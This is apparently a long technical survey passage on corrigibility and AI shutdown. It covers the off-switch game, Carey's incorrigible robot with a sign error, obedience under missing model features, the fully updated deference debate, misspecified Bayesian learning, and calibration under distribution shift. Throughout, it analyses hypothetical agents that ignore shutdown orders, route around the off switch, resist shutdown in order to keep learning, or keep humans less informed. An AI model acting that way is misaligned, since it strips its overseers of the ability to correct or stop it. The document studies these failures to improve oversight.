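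### Agents that would rather not hear the answer

Neth also objects that some agents don't meet the conditions of Good's theorem, either because they don't maximize expected utility or because they doubt that they will update their beliefs correctly, and these agents may prefer not to ask.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory of choice that lets agents give extra weight to bad outcomes. One version values a gamble by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. (An expected-utility maximizer would multiply by the chance itself.) To see how such an agent can avoid information, suppose the robot gives the hotel a 90% chance of being worth 45 and a 10% chance of being worth −5. It expects Harriet to answer wrongly 3% of the time. Booking without asking scores

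$$-5 + 0.9^2 \times 50 = 35.5$$

If the robot asked and heard a no, it would cancel, because booking would then score about −2.6. So listening first leads to a 0.3% chance of −5, a 12.4% chance of 0 and an 87.3% chance of 45, which scores

$$-5 + 0.997^2 \times 5 + 0.873^2 \times 45 \approx 34.3$$

The robot therefore books without asking her, because a refusal would change its decision. An expected-utility maximizer with the same beliefs would be willing to listen, but it would book regardless of her answer.

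Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* that if this kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when the goal is accurate beliefs.

The condition about updating is hard to meet even approximately. Approximating Bayesian updating to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Neth adds that any advanced agent is a physical system whose updating machinery can go wrong, and that the agent would plausibly know this. Neth's companion paper, *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that an agent with such doubts can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. In a simple model, if the robot thinks there is a probability δ that it will draw the opposite conclusion from the one Harriet's answer supports, δ has the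 same effect as ε. With a belief from −10 to 90, a 1.2% chance of getting the update wrong is enough to make the robot book without asking.

This second objection is weaker in the original game. If Harriet never errs and her answer takes effect automatically, waiting gives her the better of U and 0. No other move does better for any value of U, so even an agent focused on the worst outcome has no reason to avoid asking, and an agent that doubts its own updating doesn't need to update. Aversion to learning becomes a problem when the answer may be misleading or the robot must interpret it before acting. Real systems will usually face at least one of these conditions.

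### A robot with a sign error

The robots discussed so far have had at least some doubt about whether their plan was good. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if a programming error removes that doubt. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is an earlier name for assistance games.

In Carey's games, the human recommends an action at each step and the robot chooses whether to follow it. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ, and the robot has to infer it from her recommendations, which it assumes are almost always right. The robot also has a formula for turning θ into reward. In 10% of cases this formula contains a sign error, and the robot doesn't consider that possibility.

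The first game has no shutdown button. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A robot with the sign error calculates 2 + 52θ instead, which is 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. A faulty robot meets θ = 1 in 5% of games, and the loss of 50 in those games lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% of games can raise it by at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever policy the human follows.

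Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has started on the risky path but before the damage is done. The faulty robot ignores the order. It is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but continuing looks better than shutting down for both values of θ. E[U⁻] in the threshold above is therefore zero, so the robot won't tolerate any human error. It treats the order as one of the human's rare mistakes.

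The result is different if the robot's code forces it to obey a shutdown order. The human can then recommend the safe action and, if the robot takes the risky one anyway, order it to shut down. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty robot earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But because the faulty robot would have to obey an order, it can only be sure of continuing if it avoids the state where the button works. If it can find a path that does so, it takes that path, and the loss of 50 occurs again.

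Carey tried to repair this by paying the robot to accept shutdown:

| Design | What goes wrong | Can any human policy achieve a positive average? |
|---|---|---|
| No button | The faulty robot ignores recommendations | No |
| Button, robot decides whether to obey | The faulty robot ignores the order | No |
| Obedience in the code, button unavoidable | Nothing | Yes, 0.9 |
| Obedience in the code, button avoidable | The faulty robot avoids the button | No |
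| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Working robots shut down too | No |
| The same, with compensation for what shutdown would forfeit, if avoiding the button costs a little | Nothing | Yes |
| The same compensation, if avoiding the button gains a little | The faulty robot avoids the button | No |

The last two designs differ only in whether the detour leaves the robot slightly worse off or slightly better off. Carey considers the second case just as realistic, because the robot might find another use for the button's hardware. Compensating the robot exactly, so that it is always indifferent, would leave its choice undefined. If it then deferred to the human whenever it was indifferent, it would defer every time it could shut down, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

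Carey chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, and they determine whether the human gains or loses on average. In the first game, she could gain on average if fewer than about 6% of robots had the error. But a robot with the error would still ignore her, however rare such robots were.

The robot in the second game doesn't stop when ordered to because its prior excludes the possibility that its formula is wrong. Suppose it had allowed a 10% chance that the formula had the wrong sign. Before any order, it would have put the chance that continuing was disastrous at 5%. If the human orders a shutdown by mistake at most 0.5% of the time, ordinary Bayesian updating on the order would have raised that chance to at least 91%, and the robot would have stopped.

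Carey replies that this kind of repair would require designers to anticipate every error that matters. A wrong prior or discount rate (the rate at which the robot devalues later rewards) can cause similar failures. Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable, so real systems will need approximations, which can contain bugs. A shutdown button is meant to work when other assurances have failed, so Carey argues that it shouldn't depend on the robot's prior and reward function being free of critical errors.

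Carey instead proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even if the system's prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a system could be described within an assistance game, but he doesn't construct one. The incentive is the difficult part, because forced obedience failed in his own games as soon as the robot could avoid the button.

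### Missing features and a test for them

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about, which is a more ordinary fault than a sign error.

In the simulations, a human orders one of ten actions in each round, and the robot decides whether to obey. Each action has ten numerical features, and its value to the human is a weighted sum of them. The human is noisily rational, so she sometimes orders an action that isn't the best. The robot doesn't know her weights at the start, so it estimates them by maximum likelihood, picking the weights that make her orders so far most probable. It then takes the action with the highest value under those weights.

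With a correct model, this robot becomes less obedient as it learns, and eventually follows only the orders that are actually best for the person giving them. It produces more value than a robot that always obeys, because it corrects that person's mistakes. A well-informed robot should therefore sometimes disobey, so disobedience alone doesn't show that a robot's model is faulty.

When the researchers removed features from the robot's model, it obeyed less often than with the correct model and sometimes produced less value than a blindly obedient robot. When they added irrelevant features, it obeyed more often than with the correct model. It still produced more value than a blindly obedient robot, and eventually as much as a robot with the correct model.

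To see why missing features have this effect, suppose a cleaning robot rates three methods on two features as (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If its owner likes the features overall, the third method is best, and if she dislikes them overall, the first is best. No weights make the second method the unique best choice. If she orders it because it is quiet, and noise isn't in the robot's model, the robot can only conclude that she has made a mistake. Milli and her co-authors call such an order dominated, and prove that a robot of this type never follows one. Adding a feature for noise would let the robot make sense of the order. Extra features make it more obedient because they give it more ways to explain its owner's orders.

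A missing feature can therefore make the robot overconfident in two ways. It distorts the robot's estimate of the action's value, and it makes the owner look less reliable than she is. A robot that estimated ε from orders it couldn't explain would set ε too high and be less willing to ask her.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using maximum likelihood takes the same actions even if it is wrong about how noisy the human is. Doubling the assumed noise doubles every estimated weight, so the ranking of actions stays the same. A full Bayesian robot is optimal when its model is right, but it lacks this protection because it relies more on its prior the noisier it thinks the human's orders are. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that the theoretically optimal robot may be the wrong one to build. They also advise giving robots more features than they are likely to need, which helps only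 if the extras include the feature the designers overlooked.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" also proposes a test that a robot can run on its own model. The robot obeys every order for the first B rounds, called the burn-in period, and then reviews each of these orders as if it were the first it had received. The maximum likelihood estimate from a single order makes that order look best unless the order is dominated. If the model is adequate and dominated orders are rare, the robot should therefore find that it would have obeyed almost every order. If the share it would have obeyed falls below a set level, the robot concludes that its model is probably missing something and obeys from then on. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimates.

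With a burn-in of ten orders, a robot using this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The test is easy to run, and nobody needs to know which feature is missing. Unlike the robots in the off-switch game, a robot using it checks its confidence against evidence before relying on it.

Carey answers with a case the test can't catch. Suppose the human repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's model treats the two as a single action. The robot sees her take this one action every time, so it predicts her behavior perfectly and passes the test. After the burn-in, it takes the action itself, but always in the bad version. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore shutdown instructions while still predicting them perfectly.

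The test detects errors that make the human's orders hard to explain. It should catch Carey's sign error, at least if the robot can safely have some practice rounds, because a robot with that error expects nobody to choose the safe action, whereas the human would choose it every time when θ is 1. The test can't catch an error that makes the robot's prediction match her behavior. Carey argues more broadly that a system that guards against some kinds of misspecification remains incorrigible with respect to the others.

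### When questions cost something

The cost of interrupting the human fits into the same rule. If each question costs k, the robot asks only if

$$\mathbb{E}[U^-] - \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}|U| > k$$

The robot that believes the utility lies between −40 and 60 would give up as much as 5.4 units of it to ask a person who errs 10% of the time, while the robot that believes it lies between −10 and 90 would give up at most 0.09, even to ask someone who errs only 1% of the time. An overconfident robot will therefore treat almost any inconvenience to the human as a reason not to ask her.

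Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave examined this drawback in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, along with two assumptions of the off-switch game. The game lasts one round, but a real assistant would work for many. Suppose it lasts 100 rounds, the robot has two actions, and the human answers its first proposal by telling it to shut off. The robot learns that the first action is bad, but the second might prove useful in the remaining 99 rounds, so it stays on and proposes that. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut off", so that an order to shut off implies that no other action is worth trying.

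The other assumption concerns human error. A plan that covers many rounds is harder to judge than a single action, so the human's error rate is likely to grow with the length of the plan, making the robot more willing to ignore her. She could approve small steps instead, but the number of questions would then grow in proportion to the number of steps. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. An optimal robot would instead sometimes act without asking.

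A small calculation shows how the two remedies conflict. Suppose a plan has an expected harm of 8, spread evenly over 50 steps. A single question about the whole plan is worth up to 8 if the human can judge the plan reliably. If she can only judge single steps, each answer prevents at most 0.16 of harm on average, so the robot will stop asking if the burden of a question exceeds that. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who values the off switch shouldn't penalize the robot for sending messages. But a designer who follows this advice by telling the robot that questions are no burden gives it a false belief about the human, and it may then ask too often to be useful.

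Freedman and Gleave are more hopeful than Carey about what happens when strict corrigibility fails. Their disobedient robots typically pause, propose something else or wait for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and asking which near-corrigible behavior is safe enough. But their robots have a correct model of the human, and a reader's comment on the post argues that this matters more than whether the human is rational. If the robot knows exactly how she errs, it can allow for her errors and still learn from her. If its model of her errors or of what she could want is wrong, it can explain away a correction it should have accepted.

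In the discussion that followed, the authors agreed that misspecification is a severe problem, and one doubted that better models of human behavior could ever eliminate it. Gleave still preferred an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain to one that asks before every minor action, "so long as the robot has calibrated uncertainty."

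## Does deference end once the agent has learned enough?

In an assistance game, each answer from a person makes the agent more certain of what that person wants and gives it less reason to ask again. This may be harmless if the agent is learning the right thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the agent will also stop deferring if it has learned the wrong thing, and that an agent able to plan ahead will resist shutdown before it has finished learning. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

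### A reason to stay switched on

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* starts with a case that seems to favor deference. An AI believes that the right utility function is U₁, U₂ or U₃, each with probability one third, and no single outcome is nearly optimal for all three. It also believes that people know which function is right. If U₂ is right, for example, people pursue goals that score fairly well under U₂.

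The AI comes to favor U₁ and acts on it, then sees its programmers walking toward the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50% each. It could press on with U₁, gamble on U₂ or U₃, aim for a compromise between them, or shut down and leave matters to the humans. Write c for the best compromise outcome, and v₂ and v₃ for the outcomes people would reach by themselves if U₂ or U₃ were right. Shutting down beats the compromise if

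$$\tfrac12 U_2(c) + \tfrac12 U_3(c) \;<\; \tfrac12 U_2(v_2) + \tfrac12 U_3(v_3)$$

Suppose the compromise scores 50 under either function, a gamble scores 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and people would score 70 if the AI shut down. The gamble and the compromise both have an expected score of 50, so the AI prefers to shut down, even though it thinks people would do worse than it would if it knew the goal.

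But the AI can also avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one. If studying people lowers the value of this plan by 5, the plan is worth 95, which is more than 70.

When the AI makes this choice, it is still completely unsure whether U₂ or U₃ is right. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, that much doubt would favor waiting, but the robot there has no other way to learn about U. This AI can also learn by investigating, which a shutdown would interrupt.

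People lose little by this if U₂ or U₃ is right, but it is dangerous if neither is. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is sure it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color, and is unsure only what that color is. When people try to switch it off, it asks them for the color, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

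Arbital uses T for the utility function the agent would have after updating on all the evidence it can reasonably obtain. An agent that expects to act on T already has a reason to protect that future, so a sufficiently intelligent one should be no more corrigible than an agent that had T from the start. It also has a reason to stop its programmers from changing its learning rule, because, judged by its current rule, the change would lead it to the wrong T.

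### Can designers preserve the agent's doubt?

Designers may not be able to preserve deference by making the AI believe that it can't find out which function is right, because it defers only if it thinks people know which one is right and act on that knowledge. If their behavior depends on which function is right, the AI can learn by watching them. If they would behave the same way in either case, and that behavior scores fairly well under both functions, the AI can probably find something that scores even better under both.

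If the designers instead left the AI with uncertainty that no observation could resolve, it would maximize the probability-weighted average of the possible utility functions, as in the off-switch game. With U₂ and U₃ still at 50% each, it would maximize ½U₂ + ½U₃, which is a fixed utility function like any other.

Limiting what the robot can learn may also make it less corrigible. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies games in which a person can reveal any goal through her choice of action without doing the task less well. However reliably she acts, a standard inference method can raise the robot's probability for her goal from b to at most 2b/(1+b) in one step, which is the result Bayes's rule gives when her action is twice as likely under that goal as under the alternative. A robot that gave her goal a probability of 10% would reach only 18%, and might keep pursuing the wrong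 goal. If the robot also takes into account that she chooses actions to be informative, a single action can make it nearly certain of her goal.

Arbital suggests that the AI may even need to believe that its reasoning about its goals will go wrong after it has allowed for this very error. Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. You must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever city you choose will be the wrong one. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent this situation, but Arbital leaves open whether any of them would give an AI a usable reason to accept shutdown.

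### The replies

Russell and Yudkowsky debated the objection in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell pointed out that the robot can propose "keep observing" like any other action. If observing might do harm, for example by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the robot has a reason to ask first.

Theorem 1 of the off-switch game shows when this reply works. Suppose the robot's action is the whole plan of disabling the switch, studying people and then acting on what it learns. If the human approves the plan exactly when it is good, proposing it is never worse than carrying it out without asking, so a robot that believes she will do this has no reason to resist. Arbital's AI doesn't believe this about its programmers. It rates its plan at 95 and shutdown at 70 whichever of the two functions is right, yet they are reaching for the button, so it concludes that they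 are making a mistake. Because it sees no chance that the plan is worse than shutdown, no level of human reliability would give it a reason to wait.

Russell replied that the AI could become certain of a very bad utility function only if its designers had given every other function a prior probability of zero. He added that people would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts if the prior excluded the true function but included one close enough to give them 99.9% of the attainable value.

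Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule anyone knows how to state would leave the AI with an average utility function far from true human values. He added that the AI will stop investigating and act, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects to lose more than it gains by gathering further evidence. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that can't be corrected.

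Russell also argued that learning was real progress, comparing it to writing a square-root algorithm instead of guessing the square root of an enormous number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves. But he thought such a rule would help build an AI that never needed correction, which is a different goal from building one that accepts correction.

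Some defenders of assistance games think the objection adds little to the familiar problem of choosing a prior. If the prior includes the true utility function, an AI that resists shutdown believes it can satisfy what may well be people's own values better than they can. If it is much more capable than they are, it is probably right. If it is wrong, it has made an ordinary mistake, and more capable AIs should make fewer of those. In their view, the remaining risks are a prior that omits the true utility function and competitive pressure to build systems that act effectively even if they judge their own uncertainty badly.

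This is a good diagnosis, but it doesn't answer the critics' main point. Many researchers want corrigibility because they don't expect to get the prior right. They hope to build a system, find its errors and fix them. If the system accepts correction only when its prior leads to the right answer in the limit, uncertainty can't replace a successful method of learning values. Neth's criticism of the one-round game led to much the same conclusion.

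A more modest defense is that agents may be far from learning enough to stop deferring. Developers could use uncertainty as a stopgap, relying on systems that are still learning and improving the priors as cognitive science advances. That seems reasonable for a system that can't plan around being shut down, but it is less reassuring for one that can foresee what it will eventually believe.

Other defenders see human correction as a temporary aid and think deference should fade as the agent learns. Once the agent understands what people want, they think it should treat an order as evidence and stop obeying orders that make no sense. They add that a Bayesian agent can always change its mind, because enough contrary evidence will reverse any probability other than 0 or 1. A good reasoner that saw an event it had considered a one-in-a-billion chance would suspect that it was missing a hypothesis.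 This argument depends on how quickly such surprises accumulate relative to the agent's confidence.

### How updating produces certainty about something false

Bayes's rule moves probability only among the hypotheses an agent already has. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and an agent considers only two possibilities, a 20% chance of heads and a 70% chance. It starts with equal confidence in each. Every head multiplies the odds in favor of 70% by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and every tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. After ten tosses with six heads, the odds are

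$$3.5^6 \times 0.375^4 \approx 36$$

so the agent is 97% sure of a false hypothesis.

The agent can now take a bet on the next toss that wins 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails. The bet is worth −1.4 if the coin's chance of heads is 20% and 0.1 if it is 70%. The actual chance is 60%, so the bet is worth −0.2. The table shows the agent's view of the bet if 60% of the tosses are heads. The last column applies the previous section's rule for how often a person can be wrong before an agent stops asking her.

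| Tosses seen | Confidence in 70% heads | What the agent thinks the bet is worth | Highest human error rate at which it asks instead of betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.65 | It won't bet without asking |
| 10 | 97.3% | 0.06 | 28% |
| 20 | 99.92% | 0.10 | 1% |
| 40 | 99.9999% | 0.10 | 0.0008% |

The evidence has made this agent's decisions worse. At first it would have refused a losing bet. After ten tosses it is willing to accept the bet, and after forty it would do so without consulting even someone who is wrong only once in 100,000 times.

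The general theory measures how badly a hypothesis predicts the data by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For a coin whose true chance of heads is p and a hypothesis q, this is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

With p at 0.6, the divergence is about 0.023 for the 70% hypothesis and 0.382 for the 20% hypothesis, so the log odds in favor of 70% grow on average by the difference, 0.359, per toss. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that in much richer models, too, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth when the truth may lie outside the prior's support.

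*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples showing that, for this result to hold, it isn't enough for the prior to put some weight near the best available hypothesis. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) had already shown that a posterior may never converge if the model is wrong.

For example, suppose a coin is fair and the agent considers only a 40% and a 60% chance of heads, which are equally far from the truth. The odds in favor of 60% are 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 100 tosses, this difference is typically about 10 in either direction, which makes the agent 98% sure of one hypothesis. But heads and tails keep overtaking each other, so the agent repeatedly goes from near-certainty in one false hypothesis to near-certainty in the other.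 At a random moment, its confidence would usually be very high.

The hypothesis closest by this measure predicts the data best, but acting on it can still lead to bad outcomes. A 70% chance of heads is a fairly good description of the coin, but it makes a losing bet look like a winning one. Similarly, the best explanation available to Carey's robots with a sign error, or to Milli's robots with missing features, could be that the human had given a mistaken order.

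An agent's actions affect which evidence it gets. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study agents that repeatedly choose an action, observe the consequence and update a possibly wrong model. They note that the agent's actions sometimes never converge. Different actions can produce different data, so which wrong hypothesis fits best may depend on the agent's past actions. A robot that stops asking people no longer collects the vetoes that might have shown it was wrong.

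### Would the agent notice that something was missing?

The agent with the coin could check whether its favorite hypothesis fits the data by comparing a 70% chance of heads with the 60% it was observing. The evidence against 70% would grow by 0.023 per toss, one-sixteenth of the rate at which the evidence for 70% over 20% grows. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 against 70% would take about 200 tosses, and reaching a billion to one would take about 920, but the agent was ready to take the losing bet after ten. So the defenders are right that a careful Bayesian can discover its error, but it may do a lot of damage first.

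People's protests might provide stronger evidence than coin tosses. If the agent thinks a request to stop has a 5% chance of being a mistake, the chance that seven independent requests are all mistaken is roughly one in a billion. But if the agent decides that all seven people might share a misunderstanding, seven mistaken requests could be hardly less likely than one.

An agent will find it harder to notice that something is missing if the fault lies in the kind of hypothesis it can consider. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that an agent can be unsure which utility function a person has without doubting that she has one. If some human values can't be ranked against each other on any common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, there is no true utility function for the agent to find, but its beliefs may still converge on a single utility function.

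### When each side knows something the other doesn't

A fully updated agent believes that it has nothing left to learn from people. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* examines when an agent in that position would be right to act alone. The players have the same moves as in the original off-switch game, but each observes only part of the situation. The human is rational and loses nothing by answering.

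An agent that observes everything relevant that the human observes never has to defer, because it can make any decision that she could. In the reverse case, where she observes everything relevant that the agent observes, it can always defer without loss. Both claims hold even if neither of them knows the whole situation. In the original off-switch game, the human was better informed because she knew her own preferences.

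In most real cases, the human and the agent each know something the other doesn't. In the paper's example, a human wants an agent to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works on one of the two versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

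| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

Suppose the agent always waits. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she approves it. The average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1.

Under the best policy, the agent runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, but the legacy code now runs on version 1.0, where it is worth 3. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4. If the agent could tell her which code it had, she could decide correctly every time, and the average would be 2. So in this game, full communication would remove the conflict between deference and usefulness.

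A smaller improvement in what the human knows can make the agent defer less. In a variant of the game, the human's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent does best by always waiting for her decision, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the agent does best by running type A code at once and waiting only with type B, which gives 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always waiting. The extra digit raises the payoff of both policies, but it helps more when she knows that any code the agent asks her about is type B.

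The human can therefore learn something from the agent's decision to wait, provided it doesn't always wait. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* describes a similar case, in which an AI knows whether conditions are good or bad and the human doesn't. If the AI asks only in bad conditions, she learns from the question that conditions are bad and can switch it off. If it asks in both, she learns nothing from the question and has to give the same answer either way.

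*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that giving the agent less information can also make it wait less. In some games with limited communication, one extra message changes the agent's best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. Changing what either side observes can have these effects even if the human ignores what the agent's waiting implies. Giving such a human more information can even lower the payoff, which could give the agent an incentive to keep her less informed.

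The game lasts one round, and the paper leaves open how often such cases arise in practice. By definition, an agent that follows the best policy gives the human the highest possible payoff. The paper argues that its failure to defer can still matter, because the payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows more generally that neither corrigibility nor net benefit to humans implies the other.

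Both players also know the correct payoffs. Suppose that in the first file-deletion game, running legacy code on version 2.0 had a payoff of −9, but the agent believed it was −1. The agent would run the code without asking, and the average payoff would fall to (3 − 9 + 5)/4, or −0.25. If the agent always waited, a human who knew the true figure would refuse on both versions, and the average would be 0.

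## Do uncertainty estimates hold on unfamiliar inputs?

A handover rule protects people on unfamiliar inputs only if the system's uncertainty rises on those inputs. Researchers have mostly tested this on inputs that nobody selected to fool the system, such as blurred photographs, new languages and new kinds of exam question. These are the easier case, so an uncertainty estimate that fails on them will probably also fail under a search that favors confident errors.

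### Four signs of unfamiliarity

Most classifiers compute a score f for each class and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities serves as the classifier's confidence. Temperature scaling adjusts this confidence by dividing every score by a constant T, which engineers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. Language models use softmax to pick each word, so the probabilities of the words in an answer can also serve as a measure of confidence.

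| Method | Sign of an unfamiliar input | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No class gets a high probability | Unfamiliar inputs lie near a boundary between classes |
| Ensemble (several networks trained from different random starts) | The networks disagree, so their average is spread out | The networks make different mistakes |
| Density model (a network that learns how probable each input is) | The input has a low density | Foreign inputs are less probable under the model than familiar ones |
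| Distance in feature space | The network's internal representation of the input is far from those of its training examples | The representation keeps foreign inputs apart from familiar ones |

All four assumptions can fail. The last one fails when the network lacks a relevant feature, as with the cleaning robot that had no feature for noise. A network like that would represent a quiet vacuum cleaner and a loud one the same way, so the distance between them would be zero.

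### Calibration worsens as inputs drift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared several of these methods on image classifiers. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity each. Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the distortion grew. The table gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, across the 80 distorted versions of two image collections.

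| Images | Method | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble of ten | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

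On a quarter of the CIFAR-10 distortions, the plain network's confidence was off by about 29 percentage points or more. Temperature scaling worked well on mild distortions but helped less on severe ones. Ensembles held up best, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated than the original, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't seem to come from size alone.

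The ranking was different on advertising data, where the researchers simulated shift by replacing some of the entries at random. On this shifted data, the plain network had a median error of 0.097, slightly better than the ensemble's 0.100. Temperature scaling, which adjusts the network's confidence using familiar data, raised the error to 0.113.

In one test, classifiers trained to recognize ten classes of bacteria from their DNA were also given DNA from 60 classes they had never seen. Even with the best method, less than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct. A system that handed over every decision below 90% confidence would therefore have been wrong in more than a third of the cases where it acted alone.

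### Language models in 2026

Recent work on language models repeats much of this pattern, with better methods. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning, then tests them on other subjects. Calibration improved on graduate-level science questions and on trivia. The paper treats a third set, of short factual questions, separately as a more extreme shift, and concludes that calibration on unfamiliar material "remains challenging".

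*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tunes a confidence estimate on one group of languages and tests it on another. The average calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own word probabilities. But as with the advertising data, good calibration on familiar inputs did not reliably predict calibration on new ones. One variant did well on familiar data but worse than the raw word probabilities when tested on a different set of mathematics problems.

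*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tunes Llama 3 8B on easy science questions and reports that its method keeps the model effectively calibrated on three other question sets. These experiments show that researchers can reduce the damage from moderate shifts, but they don't provide a method that stays calibrated under every shift. They also use fairly small models, with 7 to 30 billion parameters where the papers give a size, so the leading models of 2026 may do better or worse.

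Developers can often repair calibration after the inputs have drifted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, cites a result that as few as 50 labeled examples from the new distribution recover most of the lost calibration. The survey also argues that calibration degrades faster than accuracy, though it supports this mainly with a worked example. Recalibration is practical for a spam filter, whose operators can label 50 new messages, but it doesn't help with a single action that is unprecedented and irreversible.

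Some of the shift may also be invisible in the data. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) divides shifts into observable and unobservable parts and notes that established corrections address only the observable part.

### Why confidence can approach certainty far from the data

Softmax confidence measures how far an input is from the boundary between classes, which is different from how close it is to the training data. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs by weight alone, and its probability that an animal weighing x kilograms is a dog is

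$$P(\text{dog}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5(x-10)}}$$

The classifier gives a 10 kg animal a 50% probability of being a dog, and a 20 kg animal 99.3%. For a 500 kg horse, it gives the alternative a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁶, because the horse is far from the boundary on the dog side, even though it is unlike any animal in the training data.

Temperature scaling doesn't fix this. With T = 10, the classifier is less confident about ordinary dogs, but it still gives the horse only about a 2 in 100 billion chance of not being a dog. An ensemble doesn't fix it either if every member has learned that heavier animals are more likely to be dogs, because they will all be nearly certain that the horse is a dog.

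*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this also happens in a large class of neural networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

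The proof follows a straight line outwards from the origin. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can't return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, with t measuring distance along the line, each score has the form

$$f_k(t) = a_k + b_k t$$

If one class has the largest slope b, the gap between its score and every other score grows in proportion to t, and its softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same linear part in any region, so ties for the largest slope can occur only in a negligible set of directions.

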